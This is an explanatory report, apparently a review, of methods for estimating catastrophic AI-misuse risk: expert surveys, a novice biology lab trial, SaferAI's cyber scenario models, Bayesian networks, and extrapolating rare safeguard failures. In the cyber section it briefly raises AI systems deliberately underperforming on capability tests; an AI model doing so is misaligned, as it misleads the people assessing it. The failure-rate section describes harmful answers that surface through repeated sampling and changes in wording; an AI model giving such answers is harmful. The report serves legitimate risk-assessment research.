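|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks or mass harm, with over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage | Five years to 2030 | 21% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe, over 10% of people killed | By 2030 | 0.08% to 1% (medians) |

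Combining the 24 risks in the Delphi survey wouldn't give a reliable total either. Experts gave 18 of them a probability of at least 10%. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues warn that they didn't ask experts about this joint probability and that the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some categories also overlap. AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could count both as a weapons risk and as a "dangerous capability", a separate category that experts put at 21.5%.

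This panel's estimates may also be high because its members were specialists in AI risk, some of them had volunteered, and they rated only the risks they knew best. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts and less well calibrated than proven forecasters.

### Three ways to pool the same answers

The table also mixes means with medians, which can make a large difference. Suppose three experts put the annual risk of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%. Then the pooled forecast depends on the method:

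| Method | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean (the cube root of the product) | 0.2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 3.4% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if exactly one expert is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. It then gives the expected risk, as it does for one analyst's uncertain rate. Its weakness here is that one expert's estimate accounts for 99% of the mean. If that expert typed 10% but meant 1%, correcting the error would lower the mean to 0.37%.

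The geometric mean suits a different kind of disagreement, in which everyone estimates the same rate from similar evidence and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Averaging the logarithms then cancels some of the errors. The result is a central estimate, like the median of a lognormal distribution, so the expected risk is somewhat higher. Very low answers can also lower it a lot. If the first expert had said 1 in 100 million, the geometric mean would fall from 0.2% to 0.01%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

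Medians protect against careless or extreme answers, and they describe the middle of the panel well. But the median here would still be 0.1% if the third expert had said 90%, so someone who uses it to decide on precautions is ignoring how high the highest estimate is.

Experts on catastrophic misuse often disagree about how the world works, for example about whether any known virus design could start an epidemic. That favours using the arithmetic mean of their answers for decisions, provided somebody first checks that the experts who gave the highest answers had good reasons for them. The geometric mean is better if the experts differ mostly because they are guessing at the same small number. Readers can choose between the two means if a report gives the individual answers.

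Real surveys show gaps of this kind. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

The 21% in the Delphi survey is an arithmetic mean, so it could come from a panel in which everybody said 21%, or from one in which about a fifth of the experts were certain of catastrophe and the rest saw no chance of it. The actual panel was between these extremes, and Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. The 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5% describes how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how much the experts disagreed. It would shrink if more people took part, even if they disagreed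 just as much.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI helps people at a laboratory bench, a question surveys can't settle. The researchers, with Righetti among the senior authors, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet but no AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

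The participants worked alone on five tasks with harmless materials. Three formed a core sequence that models how someone would produce a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff provided the equipment and materials but no instructions, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Very few participants finished the core sequence: four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

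AI seems to have helped people start tasks more than it helped them finish. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA pieces and materials to use, and novices had trouble noticing the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

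Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. They chose this analysis after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

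### No significant difference

The difference between 5.2% and 6.6% was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so low that, by their calculation, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

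The result is a little over twice as likely if AI had no effect as if it doubled the odds of success. This comparison uses whatever success rate without AI best fits the data in each case. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should still give the doubling about a 30% chance.

Even so, the trial makes very large effects unlikely. A standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group. The main scenario in the GovAI model assumes a gain of 10 points for STEM graduates in a three-month trial. The novices in this trial, who used mid-2025 models for eight weeks, probably gained less than that.

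Studies of computer-based tasks have found much larger gains. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that AI can bring people with limited training up to expert level or beyond. On eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review. These findings are compatible with the laboratory trial's, because making an experiment work takes more than correct answers. An analyst who used 4.16 as the gain in laboratory success would be assuming that knowledge was the only obstacle.

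*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cites the 153-person trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory. No randomised trial of the same kind appears to have been published with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues point out that most other hands-on studies have been very short or had ten participants or fewer.

### What forecasters made of the result

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%, compared with 8% and 16% for superforecasters. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain, but expertise in virology didn't guarantee a good forecast of what novices could do.

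The two forecasting errors went in opposite directions. In the earlier survey, respondents expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a written test. In this one, respondents overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Throughout the trial, the AI group had access to models including o3, which had already matched the virologists. The result is a good reason to doubt that passing the test alone should raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. It is weaker evidence about trained biologists, who can more easily spot an AI's mistakes and account for most of the baseline risk in the GovAI model.

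Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change makes sense because the question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people as well as attacks by novices.

The spread of the forecasts was much larger than this change. In the first round, the middle half of them ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range narrowed considerably in the second round, but by then the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results, so some of the agreement may come from people moving towards the group rather than from better evidence.

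### From a trial result to a model parameter

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group completed the core tasks and only 5% of the internet group did, the median forecast of the risk of a large outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the forecast risk. Taken at face value, this is consistent with about a third of the baseline risk coming from people whose chance of success would rise fivefold, and the rest from people AI would not help.

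The GovAI model produces a similar result. Its total rises from 0.16% to 0.33% a year when the chance of laboratory success is multiplied by five for STEM graduates and for the group without relevant training, but not for biology PhDs. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although Righetti used the earlier survey to set some of his inputs, and the two totals cover different events.

The same model can show what the actual trial would imply. STEM graduates' baseline laboratory success is 1%, so multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.4%. They account for only about 19% of the baseline risk, so the total rises by about 8%. Other ways of applying the result give quite different totals:

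| Change to the GovAI baseline | Annual risk | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162% | |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success × 1.4 | 0.175% | up 8% |
| The same, at the low end of the interval (× 0.74) | 0.154% | down 5% |
| The same, at the high end (× 2.62) | 0.213% | up 31% |
| STEM graduates gain 1.4 times at each of three tasks (× 2.7) | 0.217% | up 34% |
| All three groups' laboratory success × 1.4 | 0.227% | up 40% |

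Two of the rows use 1.4 in ways the trial doesn't support. Applying it at each of three tasks assumes that the gains multiply, but Hong and colleagues' estimate for the whole core sequence is only 1.32. Applying it to all three groups assumes that AI helps PhDs as much as novices, and the trial included no experts. The 8% is the simplest reading, but only an illustration, because a ratio estimated for a typical task with 2025 models may not hold for a whole pathway today.

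One problem is that the ratio depends on the success rate without AI. In the trial, 55.3% of participants succeeded at growing cells without AI, so AI could not have raised that rate by more than a factor of 1.8. The actual ratio was 1.25. If AI multiplies the odds of success instead of the probability, the same help would raise a 1% chance to nearly 1.8%. A ratio measured on an easy task can therefore be too low for a hard one, or too high if the hard task fails for reasons that advice can't fix.

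The trial also left out much of the pathway. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and they had no reason to hide their work. AI might help more or less with these stages than with those tested. The trial didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack either, which accounted for much of the added risk in Righetti's main scenario.

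Finally, models released since the summer of 2025 may make fewer of the mistakes that held the novices back, and people are becoming more practised at using AI. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. However, they had switched off safety classifiers, so an attacker using the public versions might have received less help than the participants did. The forecasters predicted that if the trial were repeated, the AI group's median completion rate would rise only slowly, from 7% in 2026 to 11% in 2030.

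A repeat with another 150 people would probably be too small to distinguish those rates. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Recording how far each person gets could reveal a change with fewer participants, because partial successes, like near misses at reactors, are much more common than complete ones. Analysts would still have to estimate how often someone who gets further goes on to finish.

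## SaferAI's scenario models: which pathways are counted and which are missed

The GovAI model covers one pathway, and the laboratory trial tested only part of one. To estimate the total risk, an analyst has to cover many pathways and decide which ones to include. The research organisation SaferAI has published the fullest worked example. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

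1. Divide the risk by attacker, target and means of attack, and choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the harm per success.
3. Estimate these numbers for attackers without AI.
4. Choose test results that indicate what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts how each level of test performance would change the estimates.
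6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and measures harm in dollars of damage a year. Cyberattacks are a good place to start because they are common enough for analysts to base many of the inputs on incident records.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

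The methodology paper sorts attackers into five levels, from hobbyists to the most capable states. Combining these with lists of targets and types of attack gives 560 combinations. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that had been common, dropped unrealistic ones and removed near-duplicates. This left nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in target size, to test whether AI helps attackers take on larger, better-defended victims.

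They also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, which was a sensible use of limited time. Their main result is that the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. Because the selection favoured attacks that AI was likely to worsen, this doesn't mean that AI worsens seven-ninths of all cyberattacks, and the two scenarios with no increase are more surprising than the seven with one.

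The nine scenarios cover less than 2% of the 560 combinations. They probably account for much more than 2% of the risk, since many of the other combinations hardly ever happen. But nobody knows their actual share, so adding up the nine results doesn't give the total risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge giving up breadth because experts could make credible estimates only for detailed scenarios.

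SaferAI also acknowledges a bias towards familiar attacks. Experts had told its researchers that AI might lead to unprecedented combinations, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving vehicles with a new kind of computer worm. The researchers expected such attacks to make up only a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, which is reasonable for that period but much less so for ten years.

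### From a test score to a probability

The cyber study divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 kinds of goal that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so the modellers left out steps that an attacker could fail at and still continue.

Most of the baseline estimates come from incident data and case studies and were then reviewed by an expert. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and three changed numbers, and an expert who spots a wrong number may still overlook a missing step.

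Experts estimated the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. Multiplying these estimates gives the right overall chance if an attacker can reach a step only by passing all the earlier ones, and if the experts take that into account. Otherwise the result will be too low. In the earlier example, one in ten attackers is skilled and has a 50% chance of passing each step, while the rest have a 1% chance. Over ten steps, the true chance of success is about 1 in 10,000. An expert who took into account only success at the previous step would get about 1 in 37,000.

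Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, to estimate what AI adds. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. For each chosen task, they asked experts to assume it was the hardest one an AI system could reliably do, and to estimate how likely attackers using that system would be to succeed at a given step.

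With this approach, analysts can look up the estimate for a new AI system from its test score without asking the experts again. However, neither benchmark tests persuasion, even though several of the attacks begin by deceiving somebody, so the modellers had to assume that a system's skill with software indicates how well it can persuade people.

Every scenario also depends on accurate test scores. A score can be too low because the testers failed to draw out the system's full ability, or because the system deliberately underperformed. Either error would make the estimates too low in all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues did not model this possibility, but they expect that it would outweigh every other input if it were included.

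### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide up to 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with ranges and reasons.

The nine scenarios together required thousands of estimates. For eight of the scenarios, Murray and colleagues had one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five simulated experts with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

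They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

These differences multiply, so if the simulated estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were all 70% lower than the human ones, the simulated estimate of total damage would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% (about 1/37) of the human estimate, even if the two groups agreed on every probability. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated estimate.

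Neither group's estimates can be checked against the truth. Murray and colleagues think the simulated estimates may be too low. The simulated experts were also inconsistent, sometimes predicting less harm from a more capable AI system. The human experts' estimates rose more steadily with task difficulty, but this may be only because they saw all the tasks side by side. They also made mistakes. For example, one gave a figure with AI assistance that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

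The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but their agreement is weak evidence that they were right, since five characters played by one AI model probably share its errors. The human experts' confidence wasn't a reliable guide to their accuracy either. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to give a wider range, yet the correlation between distance from the average and width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts whose estimates were far from the average were as confident as their colleagues.

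Jackson and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also object that using simulated experts is circular, because AI systems would be judging the dangers of systems much like themselves. More capable systems might also give biased answers. Jackson and colleagues still want more research on the approach because so few people understand both AI and the relevant threats.

### The results and their uncertainty

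Each round of the simulation picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's estimates, which preserves part of the dependence between factors. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of three factors and another thinks it will change none of them. Keeping each expert's answers together multiplies the product of the factors by an average of (8 + 1)/2 = 4.5. Picking an expert separately for each factor would multiply it by an average of only 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

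The models also don't account for the fact that more people would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average values rather than how much individual attacks vary. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably makes the total too low when a few extreme attacks cause much of the harm.

In the ransomware scenario, the results from the human experts' estimates were so skewed that the mean was above the middle half of the results, so a few very high values accounted for much of the expected damage. Across all nine scenarios, AI raised the risk in different ways, sometimes mainly by making attacks more frequent and sometimes by making them more likely to succeed or more damaging. It didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The estimated risk was much higher still for a hypothetical AI system that could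 do every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

SaferAI has made at least one testable prediction. Its model implies that each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, and SaferAI expects the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. Showing that AI was the cause would still be hard, since AI systems and cybercrime are both changing quickly.

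Biological attacks are too rare for such a test. Murray and colleagues believe their method would also work for biological and chemical weapons, but by the end of 2025 they had tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The 2026 workshop paper describes only the cyber application. Jackson and colleagues also point out that biological and chemical threats have no equivalent of ATT&CK, the shared catalogue of cyberattack steps.

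*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a path from a capable AI model to the release of a weapon and mass casualties, but doesn't quantify it. Chin classifies the harm from such weapons as falling mainly on those directly involved, which poorly describes a contagious disease. An analyst who relied on that label could leave out most of the deaths.

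### Scenarios, networks and searches

Separate scenarios are only one way to organise a risk model. The workshop paper also describes a Bayesian network and a systematic search for hazards:

| Structure | Where the analyst starts | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scenarios | Selected attacks | Detailed enough for experts to estimate each step | Leaves out attacks that nobody selected |
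| Bayesian network | Conditions that affect the risk | Represents dependence directly | Needs many probabilities |
| Hazard search | Features of the AI system | Less likely to overlook a type of hazard | Produces long lists and rough estimates |

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a Bayesian network to decide when the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks has become unacceptable. SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but each covers a single type of attack, and its steps are linked mainly by a shared test score. Jackson and colleagues want to connect the conditions that contribute to the whole risk, including defences.

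A small example shows the benefit, especially when new evidence arrives. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI system is good at helping people fix failed experiments. If it is, an attacker has a 50% chance of success at each of two steps, and if it isn't, 5%. The average chance at each step is 14%. Multiplying the averages gives 2%, which is too low, as in the earlier two-step examples. A network that includes the shared cause gives 5.2%.

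Suppose the system passes a test at the first step. A system with this ability would pass 80% of the time, and one without it 10% of the time. The probability that the system has the ability rises from 20% to 67%, and the chance of success at both steps rises to nearly 17%. An analyst who raised only the estimate for the tested step would put the chance of success at both steps at 4.9%. In a network, evidence about one step also changes the estimates for every other step with the same cause.

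A Bayesian network can require many probabilities. If an event depends on three yes-or-no conditions, the analyst has to supply a probability for each of eight combinations. With ten conditions, there are 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they have difficulty representing a contest in which attackers and defenders keep responding to each other.

The hazard search comes from *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues. According to Jackson and colleagues, the search starts from an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. Analysts examine how these could combine to cause harm, then work backwards from possible harms to the features that would enable them. They consider harm from systems that succeed at a task and from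 systems that fail.

This is a better way to find unfamiliar pathways than choosing from past attacks, but Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios. The search also gives each likelihood as a broad band rather than a single number. Broad bands are appropriate when evidence is poor, but they make the total just as uncertain. If thirty separate pathways each have an annual probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the total is between about 0.3% and 3%.

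The three approaches could be combined: a hazard search could list pathways, scenario models could quantify the most important ones, and a network could connect those with shared causes. But each added parameter makes dependence harder to estimate. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs, any of which might be correlated, while ten parameters form 45. Fifty parameters would form 1,225 pairs.

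Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong reason to keep models small, because guesses about the correlations can add more uncertainty than they remove. A simpler option is to assume that one shared factor, such as the AI system's general ability, causes most of the correlation. For ten parameters, the analyst needs ten estimates of how strongly each parameter depends on that factor, instead of 45 correlations. This ignores any extra correlation between particular pairs of parameters.

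### Why missing pathways are hard to notice

A model can represent dependence perfectly and still leave out important pathways. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein found in *Fault Trees* (1978) that people are poor at noticing such gaps. They showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems", to which people assigned about 8 failures in 100.

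Another group saw the tree with three of the named branches removed. The first group had assigned 39 failures to those three branches, so the second group should have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14. Experienced mechanics also failed to notice much of what was missing.

The problem could be worse in a model of misuse. The people in the experiment knew that the car had failed and had to account for all 100 failures, so they had to assign a missing branch's share to the remaining branches. In a misuse model, the probabilities of the pathways don't have to add up to any fixed number, so if the analyst forgets a pathway, the total omits its risk.

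Listing more pathways can cause the opposite error. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people estimated, on average, that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their average answers added up to 73%. Breaking a category into parts (unpacking) reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, but it can also make them give each part too much weight. Fischhoff and colleagues found a similar effect when they split one branch of the car's fault tree into two.

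A short list of pathways can make the estimated risk too low, while a long and detailed list can make it too high. Murray and colleagues describe a related trade-off. Smaller steps are easier to estimate, but an expert asked for the overall chance of getting into a network may account for methods that a list of specific techniques would miss.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current models give estimates closer to lower bounds on the total risk, because they cover only some scenarios. They think such models can still help compare precautions, but are less suitable for showing that a system is safe. A model's total is a lower bound only if its estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high. If a model covers half of the true risk but overestimates that half by a factor of three, its total will be 50% too high.

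### Making room for the unlisted

One remedy is to add an explicit allowance for unlisted pathways, as Kaplan and Garrick did with their row named "other". Bayesian networks have a standard way to do this, called a leak term, which is the probability that something outside the model causes the event. With a leak of L, the earlier formula for two independent routes becomes:

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − L)

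Murray and colleagues acknowledge the importance of this term but set it to zero for simplicity. Omitting it matters little when the listed pathways are likely to work. If two pathways have a 30% and a 20% chance of working, a leak term of 0.5% raises the total only from 44.0% to 44.3%. But if their chances are 0.2% and 0.1%, the same leak term raises the total from 0.3% to 0.8%. Catastrophic misuse is more like the second case, since every listed pathway is unlikely.

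The size of the allowance is hard to justify. For cyberattacks, analysts could check how much of last year's damage came from attacks outside their scenarios. If a third of it did, they should multiply the total for the listed scenarios by 1.5. Rasmussen's team could estimate the risk from fires after one happened at Browns Ferry. Analysts of biological attacks have no such record, so they have to rely on judgement, and the fault-tree experiment suggests that their allowance will probably be too small.

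Jackson and colleagues also recommend ensembles, in which analysts build several models with different assumptions and compare the results. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage, but the same precaution may help most in both, and that can be enough for a decision. If the best precaution also differs, analysts can look for the assumption responsible.

Nobody can weight models of catastrophes that have never happened by how well they have predicted, as weather forecasters do when they combine models. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence if they all started from the same list of pathways, because any pathway missing from the list will be missing from all of them.

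Separate lists would be more informative. Suppose one team lists 20 pathways and another, working independently, lists 15, including 10 that are on the first list. The second team found half of the first team's pathways. If it also found half of all pathways, there are about 30 in total, and 5 are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. The true number of pathways is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones. The method also estimates only the number of missing pathways, and these could account for almost none of the risk or most of it.

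*Dark Speculation*, by Carpenter and colleagues, proposes a scenario method that could help find the missing pathways. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Writing new scenarios moves some from the third group into the second.

Part of this has a precedent in a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from an invented attack on Atlanta, described down to the street corner and the time of day. Carpenter and colleagues also want estimates of probability, which the programme does not require.

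They recommend detailed stories that explain what causes the harm and what might limit it. Such detail helps an underwriter estimate losses and may reveal a precaution, but it can distort the probability estimate. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, yet can make it more convincing. Keeping the underwriters separate from the writers doesn't fully solve this problem, because the underwriters still read the stories. Before reading a story, they could estimate the probability of any attack of the size it describes. The probability they then give the story should not be higher than that estimate.

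## Rare safeguard failures across very many queries

Every pathway that relies on forbidden help from a public AI system requires the system's safeguards to fail. A failure can be extremely unlikely for any one query, but people send AI systems billions of queries a day. If each query independently has a 1 in a billion chance of a failure, the repetition formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a billion queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, with a million queries that each have a 1 in a million chance of a failure. They put the chance of at least one failure at about 1, but that is the expected number of failures. The chance is again 63%.

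Ordinary testing can't rule out rates this low. If ten thousand test queries produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At a billion queries a day, that rate would produce about 300,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in a billion, a developer would need about three billion test queries without a failure. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore expect events that nobody saw during development to become prominent once a model is in public use.

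The count also depends on what the developer calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents. Its comparison of models changed with the definition of failure, partly because the broader definitions counted gibberish. An analyst of catastrophic misuse should count only answers that would help an attacker.

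A model's answers vary by chance, so testing each query only once reveals little. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its most likely response. When it responded to each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Many queries that look safe therefore have a small probability of failure, which researchers can use to estimate risks they have not yet observed.

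### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test set to forecast the highest failure probability among a much larger number of queries. They estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each test query and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high, then fit a straight line and extend it. The point on the line for a share of 1 in 100,000 is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries.

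The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line approximately straight at high scores.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of test queries have a failure probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000, and the riskiest 0.1% have one of at least 1 in 100,000. A tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the logarithm of the probability by five-sixths, and on a straight line every further tenfold increase does the same:

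| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 billion (forecast) | 1 in 47 |

Extending the line magnifies small errors in the measurements. If the second measurement had been 1 in 50,000, the forecast for a billion queries would have been about 1 in 12.

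To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the measured values. They mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating thousands of answers, but this excluded answers that gave the same information in other words.

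The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries from 900. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% missed by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a lognormal distribution to all the test queries.

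A smaller test counted how many generated answers contained a telltale keyword. In some cases, no query in the test set had a failure probability above 50%, but one in the larger set did. The method predicted this 75% of the time.

The forecasts can fail if the test queries differ from those people later send. Attackers change their queries in response to the model, and Jones and colleagues did not test for this. A small test set may also contain none of the most dangerous queries, in which case the line describes only the milder ones. The largest simulated deployments were at most a few hundred times the size of the biggest test sets. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody can easily check a forecast at that scale.

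Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking wording changes can shift a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording of a request is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to everyone who makes that request.

### Estimating rare outputs

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), estimated the small probability that a model would produce one particular token (a word or part of a word) when given random input, without extrapolating from a set of queries. The model always chose its highest-scoring token, so only the input was random.

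Two of the four methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the rare output more common. To correct for the change, it weights each input that produces the output by its original probability divided by its altered one. For example, if 10% of inputs drawn from the altered distribution produce the output, and each of those inputs is 100,000 times less likely under the original distribution, the output's estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.00001, or 1 in a million.

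The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal calculations. The better one recorded the numbers inside the model just before it chose a token and split each record into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, treating them as independent, and counted how many combinations would produce the rare token. With 65,536 records, there are about 4.3 billion combinations.

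Wu and Hilton tested the methods on three very small models and eight types of random input. They chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they had measured with 4.3 billion random inputs per case. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. On the largest model, the best importance-sampling method had a typical error of about a factor of five, compared with a factor of 14 for guessing the same number every time. Both importance-sampling methods did better on average than the extrapolation methods.

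These results were better than a developer could expect in practice, because Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities for a real system. When they retested the methods, importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The method of recombining parts tended to overestimate, because the parts were not independent. Overestimating is a safer error for a developer mainly worried about missing a danger.

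Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones and multiplies their conditional probabilities, as analysts do with the steps of a pathway. For example, nine stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in a billion. In tests that penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method was more accurate than the recombining method on two of the three small models and about as accurate on the third.

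Wu and Hilton acknowledged that single tokens are unrealistic, since the harms people worry about involve long answers. Angell and colleagues have since applied importance sampling to whole answers, using a model altered to give harmful answers more often. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with ordinary sampling. Those probabilities are still far higher than 1 in a billion.

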